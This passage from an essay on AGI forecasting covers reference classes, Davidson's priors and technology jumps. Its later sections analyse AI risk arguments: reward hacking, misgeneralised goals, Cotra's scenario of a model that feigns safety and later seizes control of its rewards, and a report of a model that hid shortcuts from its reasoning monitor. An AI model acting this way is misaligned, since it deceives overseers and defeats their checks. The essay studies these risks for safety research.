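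The reference class problem is easier to manage for someone who makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many individual cases but can't solve it for any single one. An insurer with a million customers can check whether about 30 percent of the people it gave a 30 percent chance of dying died. Nobody can do this for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

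### The classes people use for AGI

| Reference class | Typical evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hopes for AI | Moravec's 2010 and other dates that have passed | Forecasts come too early | Every date before AGI fails, however close AGI is |
| Ambitious research goals | Fields that spent decades trying to build something | A modest chance each year | People remember the fields that succeeded |
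| Profitable technologies | Products that improved gradually under competition | No sudden jump | AGI may depend on a single discovery |
| Trends driven by compute | Chess, go, speech recognition, language models | Steady gains while compute grows | Nobody knows what point on the trend is AGI |
| Changes of paradigm in AI | Deep learning, the transformer | A new method every decade or so | Few cases, all chosen in hindsight |
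| Evolution of human intelligence | Modest changes to an ape's brain, enormous effects | A sudden jump is possible | One case, with no engineers involved |

Some of these classes don't conflict, because they address different questions. The failed hopes concern how far to trust forecasters, the compute trends how fast progress is, and human evolution whether progress could be sudden. Someone could accept all three and expect AGI in 2040, after a late and abrupt jump. A forecaster should therefore decide what she wants to predict before she looks for similar cases.

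When reference classes conflict, each side can keep proposing new ones that support its view. Forum writers call this reference class tennis. In a 2024 discussion of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, one participant pointed out that experts had repeatedly said language models could never do certain things without a new paradigm, and that the models had often done them within a year or two. He thought the burden of proof was on anyone who claimed to have found a real limit this time.

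Another participant replied that this record doesn't establish that current methods will reach AGI within two or three years. They called that conclusion a fairly specific prediction that needed its own argument, "not a privileged reference class forecast". A third compared language models with search engines, which suddenly let a computer that couldn't write a poem deliver one by a famous poet after a few keystrokes. Somebody who looked only at the output would have seen a huge jump in ability.

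The objection seems right. The record of broken limits is good evidence that the next one named will be overcome too, but AGI requires overcoming all the important ones. If ten independent limits each have a 90 percent chance of being overcome by 2030, the chance that all ten will be is 35 percent. The chance would be higher if one improvement could overcome several limits, as reasoning training seems to have done. The first participant was also fair to demand that critics who say language models lack new concepts explain how to measure progress towards having them.

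### The dispute over the "outside view"

People often defend a choice of reference class by calling it "the outside view". The term originally meant ignoring the details of a case and using statistics for similar cases, while the inside view works from the details. Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the term now covers too many unrelated methods to be useful. He had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's Bio Anchors appears on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views.

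Kokotajlo's main worry is that calling a method "the outside view" can make it seem better supported than it is. Research on forecasting supports using reference classes in some circumstances. If someone lowers an estimate because AGI sounds weird and calls this the outside view, listeners may think the same research supports it. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involved a reference class. He likes most of the methods on his lists and wants people to name the one they are using.

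Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, defended the term in the comments. He thought most of the listed methods rely on statistics or similar cases instead of a causal model of the thing being predicted. He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments on political and economic events. Garfinkel took Tetlock's results to suggest that people who rely on their own models of complex events, without looking at similar cases, often do very badly. A method based on similar cases therefore doesn't have to be very reliable to be an improvement.

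Garfinkel also used Tetlock's studies to respond to the problem of reference class tennis. The forecasters in the tournaments could choose from many classes for every question and had no clear rule for choosing, yet the best of them did well. Garfinkel acknowledged that this freedom might be a much bigger problem for other kinds of question. It probably is for AGI, because the tournament questions were mostly about events within a year or so, which gave forecasters plenty of earlier cases and frequent chances to learn from their mistakes.

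Yudkowsky proposed a stricter rule, under which comparing a new case to a class is just an analogy if the case differs from the members more than they differ from one another. Someone who predicts how late her Christmas presents will be from how late they were in previous years is using a reference class. By this rule, almost nothing in the table above is a reference class for AGI. A commenter objected that even the presents require a judgement, because she has to decide whether to count the last ten years or her whole adult life. So reference classes and analogies differ in degree, but the degree matters a great deal, because her answer will hardly depend on which years she counts.

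Garfinkel's best example shows how a loose class can still help. He had often heard that AI reached roughly insect-level intelligence when computers matched the computing power of insect brains, so human-level AI should follow soon after human-level hardware. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached insect level in the 1970s, and Moravec thought around 1990 that it had just done so. The class of clever people who compared the AI of their day to insects gives no date for AGI, but it does show that the comparison is too vague to support an argument about timing.

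Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay kept the terms "inside view" and "outside view" because they saw a real difference between reasoning from mechanisms and reasoning from patterns. That distinction fits the disagreement over new paradigms quite well, since Alexander argues mostly from patterns and Byrnes mostly from mechanisms. Still, Kokotajlo's advice to name the specific method is easy to follow. "I am extending METR's trend" and "I am deferring to a survey" are about as short as "on the outside view", and a listener knows what to ask next.

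### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to forecast AGI from reference classes. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she learns how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about how close AI systems are to it. Davidson asks what probability she should assign to AGI by 2036. He defines AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is a stricter definition than matching skilled people at most cognitive tasks.

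The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is considered equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. This rule gives absurd results for AGI. It implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The ten-year figure rises to 99 percent if each trial lasts a month instead of a year.

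Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's one half with f, a chance of success in the first year that he chooses by looking at other research projects. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 1/f), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1/f − 1)/(n + 1/f). To get the chance of failing for N years in a row, one multiplies N of these fractions, and the top of each cancels the bottom of the one before:

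$$P(\text{no AGI in the next } N \text{ years}) = \frac{n + 1/f - 1}{n + N + 1/f - 1}$$

Suppose f is 1/300 and we want the chance of AGI over the next ten years, as of 2026. Counting from 1956, there have been 70 failures, so the chance is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6 percent. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, there have been only 14 failures. The figures in the table illustrate the formula and are not Davidson's forecasts.

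| Chance of success in the first year (f) | AGI within ten years of 2026, counting from 1956 | The same, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/2 | 12% | 40% |

The starting date hardly matters in the top row. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance in its first year thought it had about even odds of arriving within 300 years, so 14 or even 70 years without it wouldn't surprise her much. The date matters a great deal in the bottom row, which uses Laplace's rule and gives nearly the same answers as Lindy's law. Davidson distrusts that kind of reasoning because it ignores what people know about similar things. For example, it would predict that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when it will probably stand for much longer, as most buildings do.

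Most of the forecast therefore depends on f, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
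| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class includes 11 advances, which took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031. But all 11 were successes, and the list leaves out projects that have failed for 200 years because they have no completion time. Davidson's cautious estimate tries to correct for this and gives a 25 percent chance of success within a century. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and gives a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

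With calendar years as trials, this gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total research effort so far, which gives 8 percent, or as a 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run, which gives 15 percent. Both figures are higher because AI research and compute have been growing fast. He combined the three definitions, assigned some probability to AGI being impossible, and got 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. His estimate for 2100 was 20 percent. No AGI had appeared by 2025, which lowers his estimate for 2036 to 4.6 percent.

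The trials based on compute have happened much faster than he assumed in the cautious version of his forecast. In that version, the largest training run in 2036 would cost 100 million dollars, with compute at a hundredth of its 2020 price, and so would use about 2,200 times the compute of GPT-3. Grok 4 had already used about 1,700 times GPT-3's compute in 2025. The isolated forecaster would have to count those trials as failures, but also expect many more trials by 2036.

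Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists Davidson's estimate of about an 11 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Cotra, working for the same foundation as Davidson, had given 47 percent for transformative AI by that year. The targets differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from what each forecast leaves out. Cotra estimated how much compute would be enough, while Davidson ignored all evidence about how near the goal is. He meant his figure as a prior to be updated with other evidence.

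A commenter on the *Grokking* guide thought the model was useless because the "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson accepts that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. He compared the constant-chance model with one in which AGI takes ten steps in sequence, set to give the same chance of success within a century. After about 50 years, the two models' yearly chances were within a factor of two. That answers the complaint about constant chances, but choosing f still depends largely on judging which projects resemble AGI.

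The model is less convincing as a forecast than as a check on the common argument that AGI is very unlikely to come soon because researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s. Davidson found that the failures alone couldn't justify a probability much below 5 percent for AGI by 2036. Going lower required believing, before the research started, that AGI would probably take hundreds of years.

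### How often technologies jump

Reference classes can also help judge whether a new paradigm could bring a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers collected technologies that might have jumped, chose measures such as speed or height, and found historical data. They then calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came. For example, if a measure stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

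The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke it. In 38 trends from about 21 areas, they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, caused by 63 events. Only 14 of the jumps, caused by ten events, were both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump.

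That 32 percent is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader set of 50 technologies, counts 12 big jumps, and assumes that a third of them would pass the stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. A commenter found this estimate reasonable but thought it might still be too high.

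Large and robust jumps are very rare in any given year. AI Impacts found that each trend had an average of about one per thousand years, which would be a 2 percent chance over two decades. Two AI trends in the study, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and performance in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The image recognition trend included AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, but there were only two earlier years of data to compare it with.

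This supports Byrnes's concession that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but it is weaker evidence against them in AI than it looks. Because the method measures jumps in years of past progress, a jump has to be enormous to count in a field that is already moving fast. The step from GPT-4o to o3 made about three years of progress at the earlier rate in eleven months. That is a jump of only about two years by this method, so AI Impacts wouldn't have counted the arrival of reasoning models even as a moderate jump. A new method that put one company three years ahead of the rest wouldn't count either, though it would matter a great deal.

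The causes of the ten big events are more useful than their frequency. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them, and several came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 a modified bomber crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, so the record jumped by decades of progress at once. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, because it was unpowered for most of its flight and had to be far faster than any aeroplane to travel that far.

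Byrnes's story about a brain-like algorithm that improves unnoticed and then overtakes language models follows the same pattern. Grace notes that someone who had tracked the speed of rockets as well as aeroplanes could have predicted the jump in speed that came with missiles. AI forecasters could similarly track how well unfashionable learning algorithms do on small problems and how fast they are improving. A forecaster who tracks only the best score at any company would not see such a method coming.

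Other jumps came from new physics or from unusual spending, and nuclear weapons had both. The first ones released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives reached only about twice as much. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Companies already spend more than that every year on mainstream AI methods, so spending is less likely to cause a similar surprise in AI. A jump would more likely come from a discovery that makes much better use of the same chips. AI Impacts earlier found the arguments for AGI being an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so", which still seems about right.

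### Four tests for a class

Past frequencies apply to a new case only if similar causes are at work. AI Impacts' data, which Davidson used, suggested that an open mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. In January 2026, that rate would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6 percent chance of being solved within a year. But the rate came from a period when only people worked on such problems, which was no longer true by November. A forecaster who knew this could still have used the data but should have trusted it less. She can also use her knowledge of the causes to choose which frequency to look up. If share prices move roughly at random, for example, the past size of their movements is a better guide than the past direction.

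The reference class also needs enough cases. Human evolution is a single example of general intelligence appearing, and AI has had perhaps four or five paradigm changes. With so few cases, adding or dropping one can change the forecast by years, as happened with Alexander's list.

Third, the forecaster should choose the class before she knows what forecast it produces. This is hard for AGI because most people working on the question already know which classes favour scaling and which favour new paradigms. She can at least write down her criteria first, then include every case that meets them. For instance, a list of "methods that many researchers expected to lead to AGI" would have to include expert systems along with the transformer.

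Small changes in the definition shouldn't change the answer much either. Nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence of progress in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating towards a limit in the 1860s, as the data also suggested. Anyone who cites either as a precedent for AGI should explain which measure of AI corresponds to the one that jumped.

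Compute trends probably do best on these tests, but only for predicting how well models will do over the next year or two. They have many data points, a plausible cause and, in METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's index, a definition fixed in advance by someone other than the forecaster. No reference class does nearly as well on the date of AGI, which is a reason to use several and to be modest about the resulting forecast.

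### Combining classes

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes shouldn't simply pick the one she finds more convincing. She can give each a weight and combine the results, which statisticians call a mixture. Suppose she gives a 60 percent chance to the broad continuation assumption being enough for AGI and 40 percent to AGI needing a new paradigm. From compute trends, she estimates a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2032 if current methods are enough. From past changes of paradigm, she estimates 20 percent if they aren't. Her overall chance is

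$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50$$

These numbers are invented, but they show which estimate affects the forecast more. Raising the weight on current methods from 50 to 70 percent would move the forecast only from 45 to 55 percent. Raising the second estimate from 20 to 50 percent, because AI systems might find the new paradigm themselves, would bring the forecast to 62 percent. People argue much more about whether language models are enough than about how long a replacement would take, and at least in this example the second question deserves more attention than it gets.

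The mixture also determines how she should update if 2032 passes without AGI. She had given an 18 percent chance to current methods being enough but AGI not arriving in time (0.6 × 0.3), and a 32 percent chance to a new paradigm being needed and not arriving in time (0.4 × 0.8). Her weight on current methods should therefore fall from 60 percent to 18/50, or 36 percent. That is a large move towards the sceptics, but it still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that they are wrong.

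Davidson treats his own uncertainty the same way. Someone who gave equal weight in 1956 to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 should have reduced the weight on 1/10 to about 7 percent by 2020, because 64 years of failure would be quite unlikely if that chance were right. The weights on 1/100 and 1/1000 would have risen to 36 and 56 percent.

A forecaster should also adjust her weights in response to evidence besides whether AGI has arrived. If progress stalled for several years while compute kept growing, she should lower the weight on current methods long before 2032. But METR's trend and the record of broken limits largely reflect the same events, so she should count them as one piece of evidence.

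### Acting on a wide forecast

A mixture of this kind usually gives a wide range of dates, and Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that it should. Well-informed people with different kinds of expertise disagree, and someone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that nearly all of those who disagree with her are wrong. Many of the experts also have wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

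Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that the date falls between 3 and 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, so his dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts of AGI. He thinks it would be reasonable to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil gave in 2023. That is sensible, but the three had seen most of the same evidence, so a surprise such as a long stall could make all their forecasts wrong.

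A wide range also explains some of the apparent disagreement. Someone who says that AI could transform the world within a few years may have the same forecast as someone who says it will more likely take 10 to 20, because the first is describing a possibility worth preparing for and the second the most likely outcome. Ord warns that forecasters who give a single year should expect people to dismiss them when it passes, even if they considered that year less likely than not.

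Ord doesn't accept uncertainty as an excuse for picking a convenient date or waiting until the date is clear. If a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't plan as though it won't. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for AGI arriving early. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have the opposite problem and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. If AGI arrives late, there would also perhaps be different leading companies and a stronger Chinese chip industry, so plans that depend on the details of 2026 would lose much of their value.

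Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Under the invented mixture above, a project that takes effect in 2032 keeps only half its value if AGI would make it worthless, so it has to be twice as good as the best quick project to be worth choosing. One reason to require somewhat more than that, according to Ord, is that work on AI safety may be more neglected now than it will be later. But he notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and in that case the two forecasts would lead to the same choice.

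## Whether talk of deep-learning AGI in general says enough about risk

A range of dates helps someone decide whether to start a five-year project, but a safety researcher needs a description of the system to work out what might go wrong with AGI. Here too she has to trade breadth against detail. The description "AGI built by deep learning" will probably fit the first AGI, but it leaves open the goals and weaknesses she worries about. She could make much more specific predictions about "a language model that learns from human ratings, stops learning before release and runs in one company's data centres", but the first AGI may be nothing like that.

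If she uses five independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the whole description has a 33 percent chance of being right. If she then works out that a system fitting the description would have a 60 percent chance of failing badly, there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will both fit the description and fail badly. She has learned nothing about other systems, so the overall chance of failure could be anywhere from 20 to 87 percent.

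She can narrow that range by checking which details her argument uses. If it needs only two of the five, it covers every system with those two, and there is a 64 percent chance that AGI will be one of them. The range then shrinks to between 38 and 74 percent. So a very detailed story may depend on a fairly general argument, and a claim about "AI" in general sometimes depends on one unstated technical detail. Byrnes similarly complains in *Foom & Doom 1* that many safety researchers agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change before superintelligence, but answer every other question as if no change were coming.

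### Three descriptions of the danger

Three analyses from 2022 describe much the same danger in increasing detail. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* starts from a general training method. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* tells a story about one company that uses it. Karnofsky places a similar story in a world much like the present one and asks what the company should do, an approach he calls nearcasting.

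| Analysis | Training assumed | Risk derived | Step that most needs the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning from human feedback on many computer tasks | AGI learns unintended goals and seeks power | Good behaviour stops paying off when training ends |
| Cotra's scenario | Much the same method, in one giant run at one company | AI takeover, more likely than not if three assumptions hold | Human raters sometimes reward deception |
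| Karnofsky's nearcast | Cotra's method, about a year before transformative AI | The same, plus bad decisions about testing and release | The company sees the danger coming and can afford to delay |

Ngo and colleagues assume that rewards come from a learned model of what human raters approve of. Raters make mistakes, so a system can sometimes get a high reward in a way its designers didn't want, which is called reward hacking. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to teach a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing to the raters, so they approved. Reward hacking is harder to catch once a system has situational awareness, meaning it can use knowledge about itself and its training, including what its raters look for. An early version of GPT-4 scored 85 percent on a test of such knowledge.

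Training strengthens whatever goals accompany high reward. If raters reliably reward convincing answers, a system may learn to aim at being convincing instead of being right. Resources and continued operation help with almost any ambitious goal, so a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to gain power. It would also have a reason to behave well until training could no longer change it.

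The last of these reasons depends on training ending. Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that it does. They argue in an endnote that developers do stop training today, and that continuing wouldn't guarantee safety. Their example is a simulated agent that kept learning throughout its life but still cut down every tree before it learned to leave some to regrow. With continued training, safety would depend on whether correction comes before unacceptable harm. This reply is fair, but it replaces a sudden change of behaviour with a race between harm and correction. That race calls for different precautions, which are the ones to prepare if Byrnes is right that AGI will have to keep learning.

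So the argument covers less than the title suggests. Ngo and colleagues expect a similar analysis to apply to several related techniques, such as systems that plan with a learned model of the world, but they do not cover them. They leave lifelong learning and combinations of deep learning with other paradigms for future work. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024 as a position paper, which seems the right label.

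### One company and one model

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex by "human feedback on diverse tasks", which means reinforcement learning on everything from software to novel-writing, with rewards based on human ratings and other measures of performance. Cotra concludes that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, the training method keeps working as models get bigger and tasks get harder, and companies work hard on everyday safety but take only obvious precautions against a takeover.

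The second assumption is close to the narrow scaling assumption, since only the size of the model and the tasks change. Cotra considers it plausible but doesn't defend it. From there, she argues that Alex will come to understand its raters well enough to notice where honesty lowers its reward. While people are in control, its best strategy is to look safe and mostly do what they want. After release, many copies of Alex advance science faster than people can follow. At some point, taking control of its own rewards becomes a better strategy than continuing to earn them.

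A reader correctly objected that a go program trained by reinforcement learning has no reason to think about hacking the computer it runs on, because that would waste computation and programs that simply look for good moves would beat it. Alex, however, trains on a huge variety of tasks, many of which reward knowledge of people and computers. Cotra's argument therefore depends on the "diverse tasks" at least as much as on the human feedback.

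Cotra thought the scenario was very unlikely to happen in exactly this form. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of training on real work with no clear line between development and use. She used the simpler scenario partly because it is easier to explain and partly because AI is more likely to resemble it if it arrives soon. She thought the argument would broadly apply to the scenarios she considered more likely.

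Part of Cotra's detailed story also applies to other kinds of deep-learning AGI. Raters' mistakes would still reward deception if training never stopped. The takeover at the end applies less well to many specialised models, because they would have to cooperate and companies could use some of them to check others. Cotra thinks such complications mostly leave her conclusion unchanged, and she may be right, but her story doesn't establish that.

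Training has also changed since 2022. Much of today's reinforcement learning uses programs as graders, for example to check a proof in Lean or run tests on code. A model can't earn reward by flattering a program, so that part of the argument is weaker wherever the check is exact. But tests for code often have gaps, and a model can exploit them just as it can exploit a human grader's blind spots.

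The first two analyses aren't independent. The forum version of the paper by Ngo and colleagues, also called *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, uses Cotra's idea of walking through an example training process. Finding the same danger in both therefore doesn't amount to two separate confirmations.

### Nearcasting

A nearcast answers strategic questions by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky took the term from nowcasting, in which a pollster estimates who would win an election held today. In his scenario, the leaders of Magma, a fictional AI company, have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They can delay release by 6 to 24 months without a less careful rival overtaking them. New architectures may have improved on the transformer, but models still learn by trial and error,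 and researchers still understand little of what happens inside them.

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky describes much the same risk as Cotra does in her story. He argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Because he includes a particular company, rival and deadline, he can ask practical questions, such as how the company, Magma, should use its months of delay and when releasing a system would be safer than waiting. The paper by Ngo and colleagues has none of these details, so readers can't use it to answer such questions.

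An obvious objection to nearcasting is that people reason badly about imaginary futures and that most reliable knowledge comes from observation and experiment. Karnofsky accepts that nearcasts are much less trustworthy than good natural science and will look silly in places. But he thinks the evidence against futurism is weaker than people assume, partly because earlier futurists rarely gave probabilities. He also thinks some features of the future are much easier to predict than others. Climate scientists can predict the world will warm over several decades, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

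The scenario also assumes a sudden transition, since it puts transformative AI a year away in a world that has hardly changed. Karnofsky says reality will probably differ on this point. He keeps the assumption because one crucial period is easier to think about than dozens of small decisions, and because an early arrival would leave the least time to prepare. These are good reasons to study the scenario, but they aren't evidence that the transition will be sudden, and readers who spend a lot of time with such stories could easily forget that.

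Nearcasts also go out of date. Karnofsky counts this as a modest advantage, because people can repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions change. Unlike his, a nearcast written in 2026 would include the automatic graders and would have to consider whether developers can detect danger by reading a model's written reasoning.

Detailed scenarios give critics something specific to dispute. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky describes AI systems that write up new algorithms and support them with faked data. A reader replied that developers could avoid most of the failures in the story by putting hard-coded limits on what a system can output. That would work for some failures, such as an unauthorised bank transfer, but not well for faked data, because a dishonest write-up can have the same form as an honest one. Still, the reader could propose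 a particular remedy for a particular failure, which is hard to do for "misaligned AGI".

### Reward gaming and unintended goals

One can assess each risk claim separately by asking what it assumes, rather than accepting or rejecting a whole scenario. Some claims assume only that a system learns, while others depend on how one company set up one stage of training.

| Claim | What it needs | After a new training stage | After a new paradigm |
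|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will game their rewards | Developers optimise an imperfect measure | Survives | Probably survives |
| Goals will generalise wrongly | The system learns from limited examples | Survives | Probably survives, though the goals may differ |
| Written reasoning will reveal danger | The system reasons in readable text, and training doesn't discourage candour | May fail | May not apply at all |
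| Regulators can go by training compute | Dangerous systems need a lot of it | Weakens | Fails if the new method is cheap |
| Danger will come with gradual warning | Abilities grow smoothly and slowly enough for people to react | Mostly survives | Uncertain |

Reward gaming can happen without neural networks. Ngo and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. The circuit it found used radio signals from nearby computers instead. Any process that searches hard for a high score can find a route its designers overlooked, including a brain-like system that learns from rewards. Only methods that don't optimise a score, such as copying a particular human brain, would clearly avoid the problem.

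How often a system cheats can change a lot within one paradigm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if the measurement is sound. In Karnofsky's story, though, companies see the number of incidents fall and can't tell whether their systems have become safer or just harder to catch. The general claim is a good reason to check results with something other than the measure used in training, but it can't be used to estimate how often the next system will cheat.

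The worry that goals will generalise wrongly is nearly as robust. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent in a small game that was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on skilfully collecting keys it couldn't use. Opening boxes and collecting keys fitted the training equally well as goals, and only the test distinguished them. Anything that learns from a finite set of examples can face the same ambiguity.

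Which goals a system learns depends on the training method. InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, had its feedback training in English but generalised to following instructions in French, as its developers would have wanted. A different learning algorithm might generalise differently, so a specific prediction such as "it will care about its raters' approval" is much less likely to hold for it than the general worry.

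Byrnes expects a new paradigm to make alignment dramatically harder and to produce systems much more prone to scheming and deception than any language model. One reason to take this seriously is that a language model begins by imitating people, and may pick up ordinary human habits along with facts. A system that learned mainly from reward would have to get those habits some other way. But if developers gave the new system a huge amount of human work to learn from, as Greenblatt expects, some of the difference could disappear.

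### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers can look for signs of cheating in a reasoning model's written steps, but whether this works can depend on a single training decision. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

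Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to go with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 went unmentioned in the written reasoning, compared with about 46 of the 126, so someone who relied on that reasoning would have missed four times as many at the end. By counting only suspicious words, they would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

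Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The evidence is limited because Google analysed existing runs rather than designing an experiment, and the main run was small. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

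Two companies could train the same network on the same data and tasks, and one could still learn much more than the other from reading its model's reasoning. Knowing only that a system uses deep learning, or that it is a reasoning model, is not enough to predict this difference. The difference arises because penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can remove the signs and leave the behaviour. This explanation probably applies to any system that learns from penalties, though researchers could hardly have measured the effect without a particular system to study.

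A change of method could make written reasoning unavailable. A brain-like AGI might do all its thinking internally, as people mostly do, and so might a new kind of deep-learning system. An architecture that allowed the longer chains of internal reasoning Shah and colleagues have in mind would make models less dependent on writing out their reasoning. A safety plan that relies on readable reasoning could therefore fail even while AI remained well within DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm.

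### Compute limits and early warning

Rules based on training compute work only if dangerous systems take a lot of compute to train. Suppose a law covers every training run above 10²⁶ operations, which would include Grok 4's. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI would take about 2 × 10²² operations to train, 5,000 times less than that threshold. To cover it, lawmakers would have to regulate projects that use ten H100s for a few weeks, including a great many harmless ones.

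If Byrnes is right about compute, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Governments would gain only a little from knowing where every giant data centre was and what it was running. He sees no realistic way to regulate the earlier research either, because it consists of people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help the people trying to replace them, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either.

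AGI that needs little computing power would weaken another common reassurance, that an AI system wouldn't wipe out humanity because it needs people to run power stations and chip factories. Byrnes thinks AGI could learn to manage without people after very little preparation, especially if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. Those chips could already exist when someone works out how to build AGI, since companies would have bought them for language models.

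All of this depends heavily on Byrnes's guess about hardware. If the first version of a new method needed 10²⁶ operations, only a few companies could build it, and a compute limit would work for a while before efficiency gains eroded it. If the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year, as it roughly has for language models, it would fall from 10²⁶ to Byrnes's figure in almost eight years. At tenfold a year, it would take less than four. Compute limits could therefore still be useful for some time after a change of paradigm, but nobody can say in advance for how long.

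The last claim in the table is that warning will be gradual. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't make large jumps if compute and research effort grow continuously. This ties progress to inputs rather than to calendar time, so the warning could still be short. Suppose developers would normally need a year to get from the first worrying signs to a dangerous system. If AI made research ten times faster, they would have about five weeks, even if capability still rose smoothly with effort. Shah and colleagues also assume that AI may speed up research in this way, so their plan can't rely on a long warning.

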